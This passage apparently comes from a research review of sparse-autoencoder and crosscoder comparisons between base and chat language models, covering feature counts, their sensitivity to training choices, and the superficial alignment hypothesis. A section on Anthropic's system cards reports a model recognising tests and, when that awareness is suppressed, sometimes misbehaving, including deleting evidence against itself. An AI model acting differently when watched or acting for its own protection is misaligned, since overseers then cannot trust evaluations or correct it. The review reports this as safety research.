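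To find the affected features, Chopra moved the original activations along the most disruptive directions and recorded the ten latents that switched on or off most often for each direction. The refusal task had 30 such latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, which Chopra takes as a sign that safety training works unusually early in the network. But with ten latents recorded per direction, these counts only reflect the number of directions flagged, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Latent similarity does not support the claim either, since refusal training changed the latents slightly less at layer 7 than training on mathematics or sentence comparison did.

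### Feature comparisons in Anthropic's system cards

The same approach can track a model through its actual post-training. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described it in the model's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training and checked that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots. It then ran an early snapshot and the final model on several sets of text and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.

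Little changed on ordinary pretraining documents. The changes were large on simple chat questions, but most of the latents involved represented the formatting of human and assistant turns, which fits the template-token results for Gemma 2 2B.

The most notable changes were on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. A latent for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on two of these test sets and was among the five that rose most on two more. Latents for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose. Anthropic interprets this as the model's growing awareness that the scenarios were tests. One of the sets used only the prompts, so the rise there cannot come from the model writing that it suspects a test. However, Anthropic had trained the model on very similar scenarios, and the model may have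 learned to recognise that style of prompt.

The team tested the interpretation by steering the model. On 100 such prompts, the unmodified model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing directions related to test awareness made it mention tests less often, and suppressing the most effective ones made it misbehave in 8% to 9% of cases. Suppressing ten random latents caused no misbehaviour. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of cases without steering. On a separate test about financial crimes, the steered model still never misbehaved, so the effect depends on the scenario.

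Some latents also became less active, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic considers this a sign of real improvement in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that later training strengthened this ability. The method is well suited to finding such a change, but it could miss a direction that appeared only after the snapshot used to train the SAE. The ranking also contains many latents for details such as colons in data files, so someone has to pick out the ones that matter for safety.

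Anthropic continued to use SAE features, alongside other interpretability methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, it monitored internal activations on a large scale in transcripts from reinforcement learning and studied how post-training affected transgressive actions. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

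## How dictionary size, sparsity, random seed, layer and data change the count

A crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty gave 3,176 chat-only latents, while one trained with BatchTopK on the same Gemma 2 2B activations gave 134. The number of "new" features can also change with the dictionary size, the number of latents allowed to fire, the random seed, the layer, the training text and the threshold for counting a feature as new, even when the base and chat models stay the same.

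### Dictionary size

Larger dictionaries often split a latent for a broad concept into several latents for narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small SAE might have one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger SAE has separate latents for its letters, its digits and its encoded ASCII. If post-training gave a chat model a single new concept of refusal, researchers could count one new feature with a small dictionary and ten with a large one.

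Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries do anything besides split existing features into finer ones. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, then inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Reconstruction tended to improve when the inserted latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE, so these latents carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no match in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", where the squared error was 3.29 for the smaller SAE and 2.52 for the larger one.

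If a researcher trained a 768-latent SAE on a base model and a 1,536-latent SAE on its chat version, around 650 of the chat latents could lack a match even if post-training had changed nothing. This is because SAEs of different sizes can learn different latents from the same model.

Larger dictionaries also combine concepts into single latents. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, each combination can have its own, so only one has to be active, which a sparsity rule favours. To test whether real dictionaries do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a 49,152-latent SAE. It rebuilt each vector from about four of 2,304 simpler directions and explained 55% of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people,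 astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E.

A latent that combines two concepts can look new to the chat model even when the base model already has both. Suppose the base model has two orthogonal directions of equal strength, one for reluctance and one for an assistant speaking. A large crosscoder could learn a single latent for a reluctant assistant, whose chat vector is the sum of the two. If the base model represents only the reluctance on those tokens, latent scaling gives a ratio of 0.5, which is right at the limit for a chat-specific latent.

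In the available crosscoders, the number of chat-only latents rises with dictionary size. The L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues had 4.5 times as many latents as the first public one for Gemma 2 2B, and 12 times as many chat-only latents. The two also differed in training text and chat formatting, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from size. In synthetic tests, dictionaries that were too small favoured concepts that both models share, which also suggests that larger dictionaries find more chat-only latents. Reporting chat-only latents as a share of the dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because that share also rose.

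### Random seed

The random seed determines the starting weights of the encoder and decoder. Many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the starting weights influence which one training produces.

An early check, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found training robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds with larger dictionaries and a newer sparsity rule, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. An algorithm then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. A latent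 counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different random seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

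Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, higher than the other study's 42% and 30%, although the two studies used different models, layers and matching rules. About 52% of the latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%.

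The unstable latents seem to matter less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable latents from different runs span nearly the same region of activation space, so they are not just noise. Each run seems to divide that region differently, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same flat sheet equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 80 ordinary concepts and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. The ordinary concepts reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If post-training adds several related concepts that occupy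 few dimensions, such as kinds of refusal, a crosscoder may find the right region but divide it into different features each time.

The number of differences found can be stable across seeds even when the features themselves are not. Suppose two models have 200 real differences and each crosscoder independently finds any one of them with a probability of 0.67. Every run would report about 134 differences, give or take 7, but two runs would have only about 90 in common. Instability is not inevitable, since Fujisawa and Kondo describe the variant-specific latents in their Qwen3 4B crosscoders as seed-stable. Training only one crosscoder doesn't show whether its features are stable across seeds.

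Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents only up to a point. On GPT-2, the share levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens. Dictionaries can also appear to agree because they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed, so a match between two of them is weaker evidence than a match between SAEs trained from different seeds.

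### The number of latents allowed to fire

Allowing more latents to fire improves the reconstruction but makes the dictionary less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues measured both on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
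| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap between seeds fell as more latents fired, and that an L1 penalty gave more overlap than TopK.

The most reproducible rule in the table also produced thousands of false chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B. An L1 penalty pushes short decoder vectors to zero whatever the seed, so a second L1 crosscoder would probably produce many of the same errors. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal random error but not a bias that every run shares.

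The number of active latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder should also affect the count directly. The ranking favours shared latents, so at a firing strength of 10, a shared latent might score 20 and a chat-only latent 10. With a cut-off of 12, only the shared latent stays active. Allowing more active latents could lower the cut-off to 8, which keeps both. But it also makes it less wasteful to store one concept as two latents, so some of the extra chat-only latents may be artifacts. Minder and colleagues kept both Gemma crosscoders at about 100 active latents and list the effects of sparsity and dictionary width among the questions they cannot settle.

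### Layer and model size

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, provide a rare set of counts at several depths for both base and instruction-tuned models. They mainly study how a model picks one of the tools available to it, such as a weather service or a calendar. In an appendix, they ran SAEs with about 16,000 latents on requests for 15 tools and counted the latents that fired above 0.1 for exactly one tool. "Specific" here means specific to a tool, not to the chat model. The counts before and after instruction tuning were:

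| Gemma 3 model | About a quarter of the way through | Halfway | About two thirds | About 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 1 → 0 | 9 → 9 | 49 → 9 | 77 → 16 |
| 1B | 3 → 3 | 11 → 36 | 19 → 125 | 43 → 81 |
| 4B | no base count | 49 → 50 | 73 → 36 | no base count |
| 12B | 10 → 3 | 28 → 31 | 62 → 56 | 78 → 78 |
| 27B | 12 → 4 | 62 → 45 | 72 → 60 | 79 → 75 |

The effect of instruction tuning on the number of tool features depends on the model and the layer. At layer 17 of the 1B model, the count rises from 19 to 125, which on its own would suggest that instruction tuning creates tool features. In the 4B model, tuning barely changes the count at the halfway layer and halves it a few layers later. Of the four models with complete rows, only the 1B model shows an increase when the four layers are added together.

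Wu and colleagues warn that counts from different SAEs are not directly comparable. Taken strictly, this applies to much of the table, because each layer needs its own SAE and *Gemma Scope 2* has separate dictionaries for base and chat models. Google fine-tuned the chat dictionaries from the base ones, so they are more alike than dictionaries trained from scratch, but a difference of a few latents still means little. The counts also predicted poorly whether steering would work. The 270M base model had more tool-specific latents than its instruction-tuned version, yet steering the base model's choice of tool failed.

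Adding up the counts from several layers doesn't give a total for the model. The residual stream carries information forward, so one concept can have a latent at many layers and would be counted once at each.

Most crosscoder studies of post-training examine one middle layer of a model with at most 9 billion parameters. Exceptions include Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size is not public, and a comparison involving GPT-OSS-20B. Minder and colleagues chose layer 13 of 26 because they expected the middle of the network to have the richest representations, and make no definitive claims about other layers or larger models. Base SAEs transfer worst to the last layers of chat models, so a middle-layer count may understate how much post-training adds closer to the output.

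Reproducibility also changes with depth. Gerasimov and colleagues generally found fewer unstable latents at deeper layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but some Pythia models did not follow this trend. Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the earliest layers and the last layer.

### Training text

A dictionary learns a separate latent for a concept only if that latent reduces the training error often enough. Suppose a chat concept is active on one in 100 tokens of conversation. If conversations make up half of the training text, the concept is active on one token in 200. If they make up 1%, it is active on one in 10,000, and its latent contributes a fiftieth as much to the training objective. A dictionary trained on the first mix might therefore include a new feature that a dictionary trained on the second never learns.

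Removing the chat transcripts had a smaller effect on the count for Anthropic's crosscoder, which lost only about a fifth of its exclusive latents. Fujisawa and Kondo's control showed that giving the two models different text distorts the count far more.

The training text may also affect reproducibility. Web pages can be partly out of distribution for the model, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues in which SAEs trained on text the model generated agreed better across seeds.

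### The cut-off for calling a latent new

Every count also depends on the threshold for calling a latent specific, even when the dictionaries stay the same. When both latent scaling ratios had to be below 0.2, the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B had 23 times as many specific latents as the L1 crosscoder. At 0.4 it had about five times as many, and at 0.8 only 10% more. BatchTopK had more at all three thresholds, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the difference.

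Studies that match latents between dictionaries have the same problem with cosine similarity. Leask and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for the *Gemma Scope* SAEs. They chose these values by checking which latents improved the reconstruction. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and one accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. At 0.4, the angle is 66 degrees and the share is 16%. Both similarities are far above chance in 2,304 dimensions, but a match can still leave out most of what a latent represents.

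Gerasimov and colleagues tested several types of SAE with different cut-offs for counting a latent as stable. A stricter cut-off reduced the share of stable latents for every type but did not change the ranking of the types. Comparing methods at the same cut-off is therefore fairly safe, but comparing numbers from papers with different cut-offs is not.

### Repeating the post-training itself

Retraining the dictionary with a new seed shows how much the measurement varies, but not how much the chat model would vary if its developer repeated the post-training. Chen and colleagues measured the latter by holding the dictionaries fixed and repeating the training.

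Most of their runs trained the base version of Qwen3 1.7B to call functions, and four supervised runs started from Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the Qwen runs used supervised fine-tuning for 29 steps on 900 examples, training only small added matrices whose parameters equal 0.37% of the model's total. A fifth supervised run was the one they originally set out to audit. Other groups of Qwen runs used DPO, a preference-training method, or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here updated all the model's weights for 100 to 300 steps.

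For each model, they ran 500 passages of general text through SAEs trained on the corresponding base model at two layers (14 and 22 in Qwen). They scored each pair of latents, one from each layer, by the average product of their firing strengths, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring pairs. The distance between two models is one minus the share of pairs they have in common:

distance = 1 − (pairs on both lists / pairs on at least one list)

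If post-training has a real effect, a trained model should be further from the base model than two runs of the same recipe are from each other. The results were:

| Training | Distance between two runs of the same recipe | Distance from the base model | Runs further from the base than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
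| Supervised, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO at 29 steps, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs on Qwen3, while two supervised runs differed by about 185 pairs. In a comparison of one base model with one fine-tuned model, all 300 replacements would have appeared to come from the training method.

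Part of the change was consistent across runs. Most of the pairs that supervised fine-tuning removed, carrying 63% of the lost weight, led to a single latent at layer 22 that fires on numbers, whitespace and markup. The layer 14 latents that lost the most weight represented boilerplate and function words. Intervening on the latents did not show that fine-tuning had cut a causal link between them, so Chen and colleagues claim only that fine-tuning repeatably changed which latents fire together, not that it changed the mechanism. Because they used a narrow set of function-calling examples, the pattern may be the kind of trace that mixing in ordinary web text mostly removes.

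The number of reruns also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. On the original four supervised reruns of Qwen, the shift was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between runs. If training did nothing beyond what a rerun does, the base model would be like a fifth run, and any of the five could be the odd one out by chance. Four reruns therefore can't give a p-value below 1/5, however large the shift is, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. The team later ran 20, and all of them were outside the range, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21.

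GRPO's effect was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs, although the training did work, raising accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks by 36 percentage points. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning leaves features unchanged. The five runs differed in length and, in one case, in reward, which widened the range the effect had to exceed. The test also used general text, so it could miss a change that appears only when the model is asked to call a function. A version of the test on function-calling prompts couldn't detect even the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The outcome is compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changes features less than supervised fine-tuning does, but it doesn't confirm it.

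Two more of their checks apply to feature counts in general. In the base model, the top 1% of active latents at layer 22 already received 42.7% of the total weight, so a researcher who examined only the GRPO model might have credited the same concentration there to reinforcement learning. Rebuilding a list on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as retraining the model with a new seed. The team had reported that DPO's effect grew with more training steps, but withdrew that claim after rebuilding all the lists on one type of GPU.

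Chen and colleagues measured pairs of latents, not the number of new ones. They note that the same test would work for crosscoder latents but have not tried it. The count from a crosscoder trained once on one chat model depends on both the dictionary's seed and the post-training run, and a single count isn't enough to separate their effects.

### What a count has to report

Two counts of new features are comparable only if both come with:

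- the dictionary's size, sparsity rule, number of active latents per token and explained variance
- the layer and the exact pair of models
- the training text, including the share of conversations and whether they used the chat template
- the formula and cut-off for "new", the count at a stricter and a looser cut-off, and a check for each latent's presence in the base model's activations
- the number of dictionary seeds, and how many of the new latents reappear in each
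- the count from a control with the same model on both sides, and from repeated runs of the post-training where researchers can afford them

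## What the feature evidence says about the superficial alignment hypothesis

Most of the comparisons found few new features in chat models, which fits what *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment, meaning post-training as a whole, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model would already be able to write helpful answers, and post-training would make it do so consistently.

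If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou's team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the rest by hand. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Only 13 training examples contained a refusal of a harmful request, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

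*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B token by token. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts, and each token it chose was ranked by the base model's predictions given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words that set tone or structure, such as "However", "Here" and "sorry", and they clustered near the start of the answer. When given a fixed prompt with three example answers in a chatbot's style, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their chat versions.

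These percentages overstate how similar the models' responses would be, because the base model is given the chat model's preceding tokens at every step. When the base model generates text on its own, one different word near the start, such as "cannot", can change everything after it. If each token matched independently with a probability of 77.7%, the base model would produce the same first ten tokens as the chat model only 8% of the time.

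### Tests and sharper definitions

Human ratings reward style, so they may favour the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the *LIMA* examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The *LIMA* version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers side by side, it preferred the *LIMA* version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%.

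They also sorted by type the errors that remained after training on different numbers of examples. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to all 7,500. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of post-training a very shallow change can reproduce. They froze every layer of Llama 2 except the last, which turns the final activation h into a score for each possible next token. They then trained an adjustment ΔW to that layer so that the scores

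(W(base) + ΔW) h(base)

gave predictions as close as possible to the chat model's. In the 7B model, this lowered the rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests from 66% to zero, the same as in the chat model. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, the adjustment recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one problem the adjusted model laid out its steps as neatly as the chat model did, then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894.

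These results disagree partly because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length in bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

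The program can use the pretrained model's weights without adding to its length, but any prompt, training data or added weights count towards it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, with a pretrained model, short programs reach high scores on many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base version of OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics, while the unadapted base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But the base version of SmolLM3 3B needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores of the two models tested. So a few examples can improve a model's score substantially without bringing it to its maximum. This reconciles *LIMA* with the results of Raghavendra and colleagues. The program lengths are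 upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. Both models' post-training also included the training data for the mathematics test. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make existing performance easier to reach.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes post-training that makes already reachable behaviours more likely from post-training that expands the set of behaviours the model can reach. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so the training method alone doesn't show which one happened.

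### What the hypothesis predicts about features

If post-training mainly selects a format, a dictionary should find few new directions in the chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B finds only 134 chat-only latents out of 73,728 (0.18%), and dictionaries trained on the base model reconstruct chat activations fairly well at middle layers. But the share of chat-only latents is small partly because of the method, since diff-SAEs find many more latents that are chat-specific according to latent scaling.

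If the hypothesis is right, the changes should also be concentrated on template tokens and at the start of the answer, where a model would choose its format. The evidence fits this prediction well. Of the 134 latents, 40% fire mainly on template tokens, and the base and chat models' predictions differ most in the opening words. But a model that had learned a new way of judging requests would also have to finish the judgment before answering, so the location is weak evidence that the change is only about format. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested base and post-trained models on judgments about short texts without a chat template. From the middle of the network onward, the effect of post-training was at the tokens after the text. Post-training may therefore act wherever the model takes up a task, which in conversations is usually at the template.

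The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that post-training should leave features for factual knowledge unchanged. Consistent with this, probes for truth transfer well from base to chat models, and Du and colleagues found that post-training does not change where factual knowledge is stored. But they also found that chat models develop new representations of knowledge alongside those adapted from the base model, which the simplest version of the hypothesis does not predict.

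Crosscoders have not settled whether the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, because about 24,000 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's shared latents have base and chat vectors that point in noticeably different directions. Researchers could test the hypothesis by sorting the shared latents by content. If it is right, the base and chat vectors should be better aligned for latents that represent facts than for latents that represent style.

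### Why a low count can hide a large change

Of the 15 new latents that Minder and colleagues interpreted by hand, only five concern the form of the answer or the kind of writing requested. The other ten respond to such things as harmful requests, false statements and personal questions, so they depend on what the user's message means. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that these ten also concern format because each selects a kind of answer, such as a correction or a refusal. But a definition of "format" broad enough to include them would cover most of what a chat model does.

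Counting latents also treats them all as equally important. Ten of the 2.1 million latents in one dictionary most strongly controlled whether OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o gave malicious answers. And a count misses much of the change in Gemma 2 2B, since the crosscoder's reconstruction error closed about as much of the KL gap as its latents did.

The experiment on Llama 2's output layer is stronger evidence for the same point. Chen, Perin and colleagues changed only that layer, so their adjusted model has exactly the same activations as the base model on any text. A crosscoder trained on the two models should therefore find no new features. Yet the adjusted model no longer gave harmful answers on the test, and it solved more mathematics problems than before, so it was not simply refusing everything.

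A high count of exclusive latents is also a poor measure of how deeply training changed a model. In the Qwen3 4B comparison by Shi and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning produced far more exclusive latents than reinforcement learning did, but it made the model worse at a science quiz, while reinforcement learning made it better.

### Abilities the base model already had

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all this and still argue that the base model already had these abilities and post-training only makes the model use them more often. The evidence on refusal partly supports this, because base models sometimes refuse harmful requests too, and part of Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction comes from base latents that fire on new inputs after post-training. Galichin and colleagues, who found this drift, propose it as a mechanism behind the hypothesis but add that refusal is more complex than choosing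 a format.

Laubrock's experiments show what "already had" can mean. One task was to judge negated statements, for example that a city is not in a certain country. Laubrock scored each model by d′, a measure of how well its answers separate true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that the model leans the wrong way. A probe on the base models' activations separated the statements perfectly (d′ = 4.54), but the models' answers often did not:

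| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base version of Apertus thus contained the information needed for every answer but still leaned toward the wrong ones. Whether post-training gave it a new capability depends on the definition. Apertus already had the capability if that means information a probe can extract, but post-training created it, at least for this prompt, if it means something the model can do when asked. A researcher who looked for a truth direction in the base model would have found one and could have missed the whole improvement.

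Post-training also changed how the models represented the information, not only how they used it. Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, only at the statement's tokens. At layer 12 this transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could use the new representation. In the three other models tested this way, the largest share transferred ranged from 19% to 45%.

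In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus 2,000 news texts, each correctly labelled as written by a human or an AI. The fine-tuned model could then tell human from AI writing in newspaper articles (d′ = 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random). On short chat messages it did worse than chance (−0.58, compared with −0.21), because the signs of AI writing in news are signs of human writing in chat. Probe results on the texts hardly changed. This fits Zhou's corollary that a little data can have a large effect, but the data changed the model's judgment as well as its style, and made that judgment worse on chat messages.

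### An illustration from Qwen3 1.7B

It is hard to tell whether post-training amplified a habit or introduced it, as a small comparison of Qwen3 1.7B shows. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, asked models open questions such as what fascinates them. The chat version kept returning to the philosophy of mind. Steering against one latent lowered the share of answers with philosophy-of-mind vocabulary from 93% to 9%, and steering towards it put that vocabulary into most explanations of soup recipes, car engines and tyre changes. The latent came from an SAE trained on the base version, so its direction probably predates post-training.

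They then counted how many answers from each version used particular words:

| Word | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| experience | 15% | 35% |
| understanding | 16% | 34% |
| philosophy | under 9% | 34% |
| reality | under 9% | 31% |
| existence | under 9% | 27% |
| meaning | under 9% | 25% |

The chat version used the first two words about twice as often as the base version, which suggests amplification. The base rates for the other four were below the study's noise floor of about 9%, so the table doesn't show whether the base version used them rarely or not at all.

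The two versions also received different prompts. The base version produced gibberish with the chat template, so the researchers gave it plain text that began with an instruction to answer a question, while the chat version had its usual template. Some of the increase may therefore come from the formatting rather than post-training. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest showing the base version a few example conversations first, but have not tested this. The table also reports word counts, so it does not show how often the latent fires in the base version.

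### Which versions features can test

"Superficial" has meant several things in this debate, and feature comparisons bear on only some of them:

| Version of the hypothesis | What feature comparisons can show | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training adds no new concepts | Candidates for new directions | A search for each candidate in the base model's activations on other text |
| Post-training makes old concepts fire in new places | Changes in firing, if one fixed dictionary runs on both models | A baseline for how much firing changes for unrelated reasons |
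| Later layers use the same concepts differently | Little, at a single layer | Swapping layers or activations between the two models |
| A few examples are enough | Nothing direct | Training runs with different amounts of data, scored on objective tests |
| Chat answers differ from base answers mainly in style | Which latents affect style | Comparisons of the answers themselves |
| Post-training adds little information to the weights | Nothing direct | Estimates of the shortest update that reaches a given score |

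A model can also fit one version of the hypothesis but not another. A few thousand examples can teach a model a backdoor that requires a new latent. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can take a large amount of training and still leave almost no exclusive latents.

Evidence from weights can also mislead. Some researchers have compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter and taken this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that for SmolLM3, one bit per parameter is 3 billion bits, while the largest training set in their study takes up about 30 million. A program that included all the examples and repeated the training could be about a hundredth of the size, so the compressed difference greatly overstates how much the model had to learn.
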